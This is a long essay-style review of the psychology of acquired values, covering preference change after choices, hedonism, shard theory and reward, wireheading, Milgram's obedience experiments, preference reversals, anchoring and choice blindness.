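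A week later, the same people tasted the wines without seeing any prices and gave them an average rating of 5.03. Compared with that, the high price had raised the rating by only about 0.2, while the low price had lowered it by about 0.8. The comparison is rough because the blind tasting took place on a different day, but it suggests that the participants mostly disliked wine they thought was cheap, although the usual moral is that a high price makes wine taste better. The price also changed activity in brain regions that respond to reward, and this activity partly accounted for the change in ratings, which makes it less likely that people were just giving the answers they thought they should.

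Children's attitudes to invented groups are closer to the values we are interested in. Tessa Charlesworth, Benedek Kurdi and Mahzarin Banaji told children about two imaginary groups, the Squarefaces and the Thinfaces. Telling the children that one group was good and the other bad changed their attitudes on a test designed to measure attitudes without asking about them, but repeatedly showing each group with pleasant or unpleasant things did not. This is a good comparison for Carruthers because it contrasts belief with mere association, which was Mill's explanation of acquired values. But the children were forming a first impression of imaginary people, while Mill was describing associations formed over a lifetime of handling money.

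In other experiments, researchers put five-year-olds into groups at random and marked the groups with something trivial, such as a T-shirt colour. The children immediately liked members of their own group more and expected them to behave better. This preference was about as strong as their racial biases and at least half as strong as their gender biases. Carruthers suggests that the children first believed that members of their group were good and then came to like them. He accepts that the order could have been the reverse, and knows of no evidence favouring either order.

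You might also like someone in your group as a means, because you expect them to help you. Leor Hackel and colleagues measured activity in the brain's main reward centre when people learned that an anonymous member of their group had received something good, whatever its source. The more active this region was, the more people gave to members of their group. This suggests that people can find it rewarding when others in even a trivial group do well, whether or not they gain anything themselves. But a few minutes of team spirit is very different from a lifelong commitment to a norm, and the connection between them depends mainly on Carruthers's evolutionary argument.

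### Whether choosing something makes people like it

If beliefs about value change feelings, even an arbitrary choice might change how someone feels about the options. Psychologists have studied this since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced what became the standard experiment. Participants rate several items, such as music albums, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen album's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls.

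One explanation is that people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something they like, and change their preferences to reduce the discomfort. Another is that they want to think of themselves as good at choosing. Carruthers argues against both explanations because preferences also change after a choice in people who seem unlikely to reason in that way. Matthew Lieberman and colleagues found this in people with severe amnesia, who forget a choice within a minute or two, and Louisa Egan and colleagues found it in four-year-olds.

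In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the standard experiment would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Izuma and Murayama (2013) explain in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* that ratings are imprecise, so a person can give two albums the same rating while liking one slightly more. The choice then reveals which one they already preferred.

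Suppose Leo's true liking for two albums is 7.3 and 6.7 on a ten-point scale, but he rates both at 7. If he later rates them many times, his ratings will average 7.3 and 6.7. When he chooses the album he prefers, it will therefore seem to rise by 0.3 while the other seems to fall by 0.3. Psychologists add these changes together and call the total, here 0.6, the "spread". If he mistakenly chooses the other album, the spread is −0.6. If he chooses the one he prefers 80 per cent of the time, the average spread is:

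0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.6) = 0.36

Leo's preferences haven't changed, but the experiment makes it look as if choosing has changed them. If he chose at random, the average would be zero, so two of Chen and Risen's critics, Brad Sagarin and John Skowronski, replied that the problem matters less when people's choices are more random.

Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times, each time with ten imaginary participants, 80 items and fixed preferences. Chosen items still rose relative to rejected ones, and the gap widened more after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern psychologists had taken as evidence for the discomfort explanation. The studies of amnesic patients and four-year-olds both used the criticised design, so they are much weaker evidence than Carruthers suggests.

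A better experiment would prevent people's existing preferences from influencing the choice. Tali Sharot and colleagues ran one in 2010. They told participants that they would choose "subliminally" between two holiday destinations. The participants actually saw two brief flashes, neither of which stood for a place, and pressed a button. The experimenters then told them which place they had chosen, such as Paris rather than London. Their preferences couldn't have influenced the choice, yet they afterwards gave a higher rating to the place they thought they had chosen. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a paper on preferences for smells, notes that Risen and Chen accept that this method answers their objection.

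The effect seems to be small. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, 44 people made a blind choice between two landscape pictures they liked equally, and the change in their ratings didn't differ significantly between the chosen and rejected pictures. An experiment of that size could easily miss a small effect, so this result doesn't refute Sharot's. But it is hard to reconcile with Carruthers's statement that the effect is just as powerful when the choice is blind.

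Researchers have also found the effect in infants in their second year who believed they had made a choice, and in slightly older children who had chosen blindly. These results are harder to interpret because infants can't give ratings, so researchers have to rely on their behaviour. Egan and colleagues found a similar effect in capuchin monkeys, but Carruthers suggests that the monkeys may just follow a rule to avoid whatever they rejected before, without liking it any less. He doesn't explain why infants couldn't be doing the same.

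Carruthers's own explanation is that people interpret their choices much as they would interpret someone else's. If you see a friend choose Paris over London, you may conclude that Paris is probably better. When you believe you chose Paris yourself, you draw the same conclusion, and thinking Paris is better makes it more attractive to you. He calls this "currently untested", but it fits the blind choices better than the idea that effort makes people value what they choose, since pressing a button takes hardly any effort. If he is right, Mara may have begun to prefer the violin to the piano partly because she remembered choosing it, but such a slight preference could hardly explain decades of devotion.

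### Does everyone really want pleasure?

A hedonist might accept all this and still say that people want only pleasure for its own sake. On this view, Mara no longer needs her father's smiles because she now gets pleasure from the playing itself, and she would stop wanting to play if she stopped enjoying it.

Mill's view is hard to use in support of this objection. He thought that people desire nothing except happiness, which he defined as pleasure and the absence of pain, but he insisted that someone who loves virtue wants it as *part* of happiness and not as a means to it. Moore attacked this in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He asked whether Mill believed that a miser's coins were part of the miser's pleasant feelings. If they are not, then a miser who wants the coins for themselves wants something other than pleasure. Mill could answer that the *enjoyment* of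 owning the coins is part of happiness. But if the miser wants only that enjoyment, the coins are just a means to it.

Mill also argued that desiring a thing for itself and finding the thought of it pleasant are the same psychological fact under two names. If that were true, every desire would involve pleasure, but it wouldn't follow that pleasure is the aim of every desire. Saying that Mara wants to play would just mean that she finds the idea of playing pleasant. Allport called the similar claim that everyone is selfish either shallow or a "useless redundancy", and the second criticism applies here.

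On the more serious version of hedonism, pleasure is the goal and everything else is a way to reach it. Imagine that Mara's dying father put money aside for her lessons, knowing he would never hear her play again. The hedonist can say that he did it for the comfort of thinking about her future. But then a convincing lie should have satisfied him equally, and he would surely have refused if someone had offered to make him believe the money was safe and spend it on something else.

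The hedonist may reply that he would have refused because the thought of being deceived was painful. But it is hard to see why that thought would have pained him unless he cared about the lessons themselves, and not only about his own comfort. Pleasure may well have helped to build this concern, as theories of reinforcement say, but it doesn't follow that pleasure is what he cared about.

This reply leaves open the possibility that people sometimes act only for pleasure, and people can be wrong about their own motives. But hedonism gives us no more reason to doubt that acquired values are held for their own sake than to doubt that inborn ones are. If people valued only pleasure for its own sake, an inborn love of one's children would be a means to pleasure, just as an acquired love of the violin would be.

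### Or other people's approval?

Someone might say that internalised norms are really a way of getting approval. Carruthers's own theory seems to support this. He thinks people evolved to internalise norms because those who did so kept their reputations, and that approval strengthens a norm once a child has learned it.

The best reply is that what made a tendency spread need not be what the person wants, as with parents' love for their children. A hunter who would be ashamed to keep his meat to himself has a safer reputation than one who calculates whether to share, because he isn't thinking about his reputation.

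This suggests that we should look at what people do when nobody will find out. In *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, Qirko describes theorists who think people often make sacrifices to reward cooperative strangers or punish uncooperative ones, even when they are anonymous, will meet only once and can't gain a reputation from it. If so, these people can't be getting approval in return. But they might still hope for it if they don't quite believe their behaviour is secret. An experiment that guarantees anonymity tests this objection only if the participants trust the guarantee.

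Cases in which a norm conflicts with approval are more informative about whether a person holds the norm for its own sake. The mother in Allport's example began caring for her child because she was afraid of what the neighbours would say, and she continued when they told her to stop. If she had still been acting for their approval, she would have stopped.

The objector can say that she wanted someone else's approval, perhaps her dead mother's. This is sometimes true. Imagine two brothers who emigrate to a country where nobody shares their religion, and who both still keep its fasts. They then learn that their late parents privately thought the fasts were pointless. One brother is relieved and stops fasting. The other is sad to hear it, but fasts as usual. The first may have been fasting for his parents' approval all along, but it would be hard to say the same of the second.

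## Values as the product of a personal history of reward

Shard theory, which Pope and Turner set out in a 2022 essay, tries to explain people's values by describing how each person's experiences changed their brain. A theory has to do this to explain, for example, how two brothers can learn the same fasts from the same parents but keep them for different reasons. Pope and Turner wrote the essay to inform work on artificial intelligence, but the theory is about people.

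According to shard theory, a person's values consist of shards, which are sets of decision tendencies that grew out of similar rewards. CHAI calls shards "contextually activated" because each becomes active in situations like those in which the rewards occurred.

### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume, as Turner did in his argument about the genome, that most of the cortex starts with roughly random connections. Pope qualified this in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, saying that genes give the cortex some structure at birth but that this structure contains little information about how to behave.

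They also assume that the brain keeps predicting what it will see, hear and feel next, and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A baby who watches a ball roll behind the sofa and come out at the other end gradually learns, without needing a reward, that things still exist when she can't see them.

The last assumption is that genes build reward circuits beneath the cortex. These circuits respond to simple signals, such as the taste of sugar when a baby is hungry, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward. Researchers call this "credit assignment" because the brain has to work out which of its many recent thoughts deserve credit.

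### From reflex to plan

The essay's main example is a baby who comes to like juice. Suppose the baby is Mara, years before she sees a violin. She waves her arms, touches a pouch of juice, and her hand closes on it by reflex. The pouch reaches her mouth and she tastes sugar. Her brain strengthens whatever it was doing just before, so she is a little more likely to grab the next pouch she sees, though this tendency is still closer to a reflex than a value.

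Meanwhile she forms a concept of a juice pouch and learns that the pouch is still behind her when she turns away. If she turns back and finds it, the reward also strengthens her tendency to turn back. Later she learns to crawl to the kitchen, point at the fridge and ask. Juice rewards strengthened all these tendencies, and they become active in similar situations, so they belong to one juice shard.

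Once Mara can plan, she can imagine several things she might do and what would follow from each. The juice shard makes her more likely to choose plans that end with juice, including plans she has never tried, such as dragging a chair to the fridge. Pope and Turner use "bidding" to mean that an active shard makes some plans more likely and others less. Suppose that at three she is playing with her cousin in the garden when she remembers the juice indoors. The juice shard makes her more likely to go in. Another shard, which grew from the fun of playing with other children, makes her more likely to stay. She may think of a plan that lets her have juice and keep playing, and bring out juice for two.

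Pope thinks values also influence which plans occur to people. In the interview he gives the example of getting someone's mother out of a burning building. People first imagine firefighters rescuing her. They don't imagine an explosion that throws her body into the street, although this would also get her out. If Pope is right, part of caring about people is that some ways of treating them rarely come to mind.

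### Ten rewards in the kitchen and one in the garden

A simple learning rule shows how reward can make a tendency depend on the situation. It is a teaching simplification and not Pope and Turner's own model, although psychologists have long used similar rules to describe how animals learn:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the strength of Mara's tendency to look for juice in a particular place. The reward r is 1 if she finds juice there and 0 if she doesn't. After each visit, V moves a fraction α of the way from its current level towards r. This fraction is the learning rate, which is 0.2 in this example.

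Suppose V starts at 0 and Mara finds juice in the kitchen ten times. V rises to 0.2 after the first visit, 0.36 after the second and 0.49 after the third. After ten visits it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. If she has found juice in the garden only once, the strength of her tendency to look there is 0.2. So when Mara is thirsty she will head for the kitchen, even though she has no opinion about where juice tastes better. Early rewards also raise V more than later ones, since the first adds 0.2 and the tenth adds less than 0.03.

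The rule doesn't predict what Mara will do in her grandmother's kitchen, which she has never visited. That depends on how similar the two kitchens seem to her, and neither the rule nor shard theory provides a measure of similarity. Without one, shard theory is much harder to test.

The rule also implies that a tendency fades when the rewards stop. After ten visits to an empty kitchen, V would fall from 0.89 to about 0.10. If her father's smiles had been the only reward for playing the violin, Mara's playing should have faded in the same way after he died. A shard theorist can reply that by then playing had brought many other rewards, such as the sound itself. Mara could also plan by then, and someone who loves music can arrange her life so that she keeps loving it.

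### How much of this is established

Scientists have known for over a century that reward changes behaviour. Edward Thorndike studied how long cats took to learn to escape from boxes that they could open by stepping on a switch. Reward also affects what people notice. In a 2016 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, participants earned money for finding circles of certain colours, and those colours later caught their attention more quickly. The effect was stronger in people whose brains released more dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the reward system.

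There is also some evidence for competition between options. Neuroscientists think that in the lamprey, a fish with a fairly simple brain, separate regions each promote one action, such as fleeing or mating. A structure deeper in the brain holds all of them back and releases only the action with the strongest signal. This is close to what Pope and Turner mean by bidding, though it selects the lamprey's next movement rather than something like Mara's choice of career.

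It is a conjecture that the process behind these results also produces love of a friend or a concern for honesty. It is also a conjecture that a person's values divide into separate shards. One sympathetic reader asked how many neurons make up a shard, whether the number changes, and whether neurons can move from one shard to another. The theory as Pope and Turner presented it doesn't answer these questions or explain how an observer could tell one large shard from two small ones.

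### Why most people would refuse the wire

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward could build Mara's love of juice without being what she really wants. If she did want the reward itself, she should be eager to try "wireheading", the direct stimulation of her reward circuits with an electrode.

His example is an evening out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". These thoughts are about friends and pizza. Few people go out thinking that pizza will activate their reward circuits, so there is usually no such thought to strengthen. We can put the argument in steps:

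1. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it.
2. Those thoughts are usually about things in the world, such as juice, pizza or friends.
3. So reward mostly builds tendencies to seek those things.
4. People judge a new plan by the tendencies they already have.
5. A life of electrical stimulation contains hardly any of the things they seek.
6. So most people will refuse it.

People can also foresee what stimulation would do to them. Mara might expect that after a week on the wire she would no longer care about music. Because she cares about music now, she has a reason to refuse. Pope makes a similar point about surgery that would leave us convinced that everything is going well. Hardly anyone wants the surgery, because we want things to go well, not just to believe that they are.

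The second step has exceptions. If someone thinks "this is going to be so rewarding" while reaching for the pizza, the reward will strengthen that thought. Turner accepts that some people come to value reward strongly in this way and that many value it a little. He also thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry.

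This concession is awkward, although Turner doesn't think pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. But pizza is an unusually favourable case for pleasure, because taste is most of what people want from it. Mara's father, by contrast, set money aside for her lessons and would not have accepted a comforting lie instead.

The fourth step is more open to doubt. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to methods that learn directly from reward which actions to take. But people also plan by predicting what will happen. If they rank the predicted outcomes by how much reward each will bring, then reward is their goal, whatever their earlier thoughts were about. Some critics think human brains work this way. Turner's step holds only if people instead rank outcomes by how much juice, music or friendship they contain, and the pizza example doesn't establish that.

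### Addiction and the rats with electrodes

Turner answers the apparent counterexample of addiction by distinguishing decisions made before and after a person first takes cocaine. Someone who has never taken it has no tendencies that it created. If people always pursued the greatest available reward, they would cross the world for cocaine, but most never try it. Once someone takes the drug, it acts on the reward system, which strengthens the decisions that led to taking it, and many people go on using it at the cost of their health and families. Turner therefore recommends keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand what addiction would do to them.

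This makes addiction compatible with shard theory, but addiction also limits what the wireheading argument shows, because people may refuse the wire only as long as they have never felt it. The argument also doesn't settle whether a person addicted to cocaine craves the drug itself, the feeling it gives him, or both, and shard theory allows any of these.

Experiments on animals raise the same problem. In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats kept returning to the part of a box where they received electrical stimulation to reward-related brain regions. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* recounts how researchers then let rats press a lever or spin a wheel for the stimulation. Some pressed until exhausted and ignored food even when starving.

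These rats don't refute Turner, because they hadn't considered the offer and accepted it. They received the stimulation first, and it strengthened whatever they had just done. Nor do rats always choose stimulation over other rewards. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making* (McMurray, Conway and Roitman, 2017), rats choosing between electrical stimulation and sugar pellets either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference. In separate tests, however, stimulation motivated them more than food did, perhaps because a rat can eat its fill of sugar. The results may depend on the strength of the current, and they don't show whether a rat at the lever wants reward or has just acquired a powerful habit.

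A different theory also explains why people would refuse the wire. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx compares reward with perception. The light that reaches your eye helps you judge how far away a tree is, but your judgement is about the tree, not your eye. On this theory, reward is similarly evidence of how valuable something is, and the mind tries to estimate that value accurately. Artificial reward is then misleading evidence, like an optical illusion.

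The two theories disagree about whether reward can be misleading. In Turner's theory, reward strengthens what came before it, so it cannot be right or wrong. The other theory treats reward as evidence, which people should be able to discount when they learn that it is artificial. Cravings often survive that knowledge. This seems to favour Turner, but optical illusions survive knowledge too, since two equal lines can go on looking unequal after you have measured them.

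### The child in the pond

Most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined their shoes. Far fewer would donate the price of the shoes to save a child abroad. The philosopher Peter Singer used this contrast in 1972 to argue that people ought to give much more, and Pope and Turner use it as evidence about how values form.

On one account, people learn to help mainly through rewards that come when the other person is present. A boy shares his toy with a crying friend, the friend stops crying and smiles, and the smile is rewarding. After many such experiences, the sight of a child in trouble strongly activates his tendency to help. A charity's letter about a distant child has almost nothing in common with those experiences, so it would activate that tendency much less.

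This is plausible, but so are other explanations. Our ancestors could help only people near them, so selection may have favoured an inborn response to a child's cries. There are also practical differences. Someone at the pond can see that the child needs help, that nobody else is coming and that the rescue has worked, while a donor has to trust a stranger's account of all three.

People's histories might help distinguish these explanations. Suppose one family sponsors a girl abroad, reads her letters aloud at dinner and celebrates when she passes her exams. If Pope and Turner are right, children in that family should grow up more responsive than other children to people in need far away. An inborn response to cries gives us no reason to expect this difference. Researchers would still have to rule out the effect of the parents' genes.

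### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to act as "teachers" in what they believed was a study of learning. An experimenter told them to give a "learner" an electric shock for each mistake and to raise the voltage every time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram counted how many people continued to the highest level, 450 volts.

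Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment, but most accounts concentrate on one, in which nearly two-thirds of participants continued to 450 volts. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which continuing to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants did so. The table gives the results for ten versions.

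| Version | Continued to 450 volts | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner in another room, cries out | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| A dingy office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
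| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Another "teacher" gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

Pope and Turner argue that people have learned both to obey and to care about others, and that each tendency depends on the situation. Parents and teachers usually reward children for obedience face to face, so an experimenter in the room activates the tendency to obey. A learner in the room activates the tendency to avoid hurting people. This fits the fall in obedience from 65 to 30 per cent as the learner came closer, and the low rate when the experimenter left.

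The Bridgeport result is weaker evidence than it looks that Yale's prestige made people obey. People often compare it with the standard result at Yale, but in Bridgeport the script was also different, with the learner mentioning heart trouble. When Milgram used that script at Yale, 65 per cent continued, but only 50 per cent did when he repeated it with different actors, which is close to the Bridgeport figure. Haslam and colleagues found no reliable effect of the setting's prestige once they took the other differences into account.

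They did find that the participant's distance from both the learner and the experimenter had reliable effects. But some participants doubted that the shocks were real, and the experimenter often departed from his script to press people to continue. These problems affect any explanation of the figures, including Pope and Turner's.

### Other explanations of obedience

Milgram thought that participants entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer felt fully responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* calls his explanation "increasingly unconvincing". After the experiment, fully obedient participants held the experimenter only slightly more responsible than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, still defend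 Milgram, partly because people may judge their responsibility differently once the experiment is over.

Other psychologists think that participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's scientific aims. *Shock Treatment* describes how observers read Milgram's descriptions of each version of the experiment and estimated how far it would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in versions where the observers expected more identification with the experimenter. But the observers were guessing, since Milgram had never asked the participants whom they identified with. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite research in which obedience was just as high when participants thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test.

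A simpler suggestion is that participants dreaded a confrontation. In versions where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, an average of 11.25 per cent of participants continued to the end, compared with 54.61 per cent where stopping meant a clash. Dolinski describes the conflict similarly in Medical Xpress (2024). A participant had to harm the learner by continuing or harm the experimenter by stopping, so it mattered which of them was in the room.

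Any of these explanations could fit shard theory. A dread of confrontation might be a shard that grew from childhood scoldings, and respect for science one that grew from praise at school. The psychologists ask what participants felt and thought in the laboratory, while Pope and Turner ask how people came to have such tendencies. Milgram's figures bear mostly on the first question, because he didn't vary anyone's upbringing and an inborn reluctance to hurt someone nearby could produce the same pattern as a learned one.

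Grzyb and Dolinski tested whether a short period of cooperation affects people's willingness to give someone electric shocks. They told 80 people to press ten switches, which supposedly shocked a learner with up to 150 volts. Half first taught the learner the material, while the others only examined him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to finish, compared with four of the 40 examiners. This difference could easily be due to chance, although the experimenter also had to urge the teachers on more often. A shard theorist might say that a few pleasant minutes of shared work had strengthened the teachers' concern for the learner. Grzyb and Dolinski had expected the teachers to feel partly responsible for his mistakes, which would also make them more likely to refuse.

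### Predicting results and fitting them

Pope admits that most of shard theory's successes concern facts about people that everyone already knew. In the AXRP interview he calls this "a retrodiction instead of a prediction". He denies that the theory can explain just anything, and gives the example of a fear of tall sunflowers. People don't have this fear, and shard theory gives no reason to expect it, because genes build no reward circuit that responds to sunflowers.

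The example isn't very reassuring. If many people did fear sunflowers, a shard theorist could suggest that they had once got lost among tall plants as children. A shard theorist could just as easily explain the opposite of Milgram's results. If obedience had risen when the learner was in the room, they could have pointed out that teachers often praise pupils for obedience in front of the class.

To predict such results, the theory would have to specify in advance which rewards matter and which situations count as similar. Experimenters could try this on a small scale by rewarding some children for helping a person in the room and others for helping someone they only hear about, then later letting both groups help either kind of person. If the rewards made no difference to whom the children helped, that would count against Pope and Turner. Their explanation of the child in the pond would gain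 some support if each group mostly went on helping the kind of person it had helped before.

### Learning from what people say

Critics of shard theory think that people acquire many of their long-term aims from conversation, books and imitation, and that learning through reward is only one of several ways the brain learns. For example, a teenager might read a book about how farmers keep hens and never eat eggs again, even though nobody rewards her for it and her friends find her new diet annoying.

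Pope and Turner can answer that reward was never meant to explain values on its own. In Pope's view, most human thinking comes from learning to predict the world, and reward only directs it. People can learn a great deal about the world through language without any reward. The teenager may already have cared about animals, perhaps since she had a rabbit, and the book taught her that eggs involve suffering. Her shards then led her to choose a different breakfast. Pope also thinks other people's reactions help determine which of our own tendencies we endorse.

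This answer is convincing if the book only told her something new about hens. It is less convincing when someone starts to care about a thing mainly because other people call it good, as Carruthers thinks children do when they internalise norms. For example, the children in the Squarefaces and Thinfaces experiment changed their attitudes to the groups after merely being told which were good. A shard theorist might reply that children have learned from past rewards to trust what adults call good. That could explain why the children believed the experimenters, but not how a belief about strangers turned into a liking for them.

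Critics also point out that people can direct their own attention. Mara may walk past an open fridge on her way to practise because she has reminded herself of Saturday's concert, although nothing in the kitchen relates to music. Shard theory can reasonably say that the thought of the concert is part of her situation and activates her love of playing, since thoughts clearly influence what people do next. But if any thought can count as part of the situation, we can no longer tell from her surroundings which shards will be active, and we would need to know what made her think of the concert.

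## Whether a person's values form a whole or a set of fragments

If shard theory is right, Mara's love of playing and her love for her family grew out of different rewards, and they may not fit together. But people usually speak of "my values" as though these formed a single outlook that they could consult before a hard choice.

Mara now has such a choice. A string quartet that rehearses three evenings a week has invited her to join. Her son Tomas is five, and she has always read to him and put him to bed.

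### Conflict, situation and construction

People who call someone's values fragmented can mean three different things. They may mean that the values *conflict*, so that satisfying one makes it harder to satisfy another. Mara can't be at a rehearsal and at Tomas's bedside at the same time. They may mean that the values *change with the situation*, as obedience did in Milgram's experiments. While the quartet is playing, Mara would give up almost anything to join it, but an hour later, with Tomas asleep against her arm, she can't imagine missing a single bedtime. Or they may mean that the values are *constructed*, and don't exist until the person has to answer a question about them. If a friend asks how many bedtimes Mara would miss for a year in the quartet, she may have no answer until she makes one up.

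We could tell these possibilities apart by asking Mara about the quartet on many occasions. If her values only conflict, she will regret what she gives up but keep giving the same answer. If they change with the situation, she will answer one way at rehearsals and another at home. If she constructs them, a new wording could change her answer even in the same place.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel used "fragmentation" in a different sense in his 1970s essay "The Fragmentation of Value", which is about worth. He distinguished obligations to particular people, rights that everyone has, the general welfare, the worth of achievements such as art and discovery, and commitment to one's own projects, and he argued that no single scale measures all five. If he was right, playing in the quartet and caring for Tomas have different kinds of worth, whatever Mara feels. Nagel thought people could judge well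 without a common scale, so she might still be quite sure which to choose. Conversely, someone who thinks only pleasure has worth can still be torn between pleasure tonight and pleasure next year.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

Economists usually assume that people have settled preferences, which show equally well in their choices and in the prices they set. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this assumption with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

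In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined that they owned each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask a higher price for it. But 127 of the students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The table gives the results for six pairs, as shares of all responses.

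| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the safer bet** | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| **Chose the long shot** | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Carelessness can't explain these figures. Suppose people truly prefer the safer bet in a fraction *p* of cases, and sometimes give the wrong answer by accident, with an error rate of *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. Call the cells of the table *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row. Then:

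ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

Dividing the first line by the second leaves p(1 − p), which comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half. So no single set of preferences, combined with random mistakes, would produce this table. Indifference doesn't explain it either, since students who reversed their preferences had rated those preferences just as strong as other students had rated theirs.

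Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and then lowering it, usually by too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly. In a later experiment, 14 students received long instructions and played for real money, and 11 still reversed at least one preference. When the researchers tried to talk these 11 out of it, six soon changed an answer and two refused to change any.

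The other three changed only after hearing how someone could exploit them. One student Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had repeatedly chosen the safer bet, but his final prices were 400 points for that bet and 550 for the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 400. The student would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the trader could repeat the process.

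*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) also found that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino used different strategies for choosing bets and pricing them, so the effect isn't confined to students who have never thought about odds.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), went further and tried to use an irrelevant number to change how much people would pay. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest numbers. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball,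 and a better wine above an ordinary one. They seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing how much either was worth to them.

In another experiment, participants heard an unpleasant noise and then considered whether they would hear it again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for one group and 50 cents for the other. When they later named their own price, the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. They had all just heard the noise, so they knew what they were pricing.

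Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found almost no effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and considered it a failed replication, although the group that saw the higher number asked for more. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the result was entirely consistent with the original.

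Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) suggest an explanation in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. In their experiment, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to generate a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The half with higher numbers asked for €6.07 on average and the half with lower numbers for €5.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ioannidis and colleagues also combined earlier experiments and found that numbers influenced prices only where participants could have mistaken them for information about the product. In one older study, about a third of participants thought their social security number was informative.

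Only two papers in that analysis used a plainly random number, so the conclusion is provisional. But *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which covers 2,601 results on judgements of many kinds, partly supports it. The average effect is large, but the effect is small or absent when the number is random or when people have money at stake.

This changes what the keyboard experiment shows. The students were probably unsure what a keyboard was worth and took the number as a hint, rather than building a preference out of a meaningless number. They still lacked a settled price, but they were looking for one in a fairly reasonable way.

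### Defending an opinion you didn't give

The experiments that seem most damaging to the idea of settled values use a magic trick. In the first, people were shown pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in 3 of 15 rounds secretly handed over the rejected one instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that people missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, a failure psychologists call "choice blindness". Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

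Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page, a strip of paper had come away, exposing reversed versions of two statements they had rated. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale state monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the participants to explain their views.

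Participants corrected 47 per cent of the reversals, but 69 per cent of participants accepted at least one, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. The unnoticed reversals moved ratings by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed almost a third of even the reversals that went from one end of the scale to the other. They were more likely to notice reversals of statements they had rated strongly, and politically active people were better at noticing reversals about current issues than about abstract principles. But people who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

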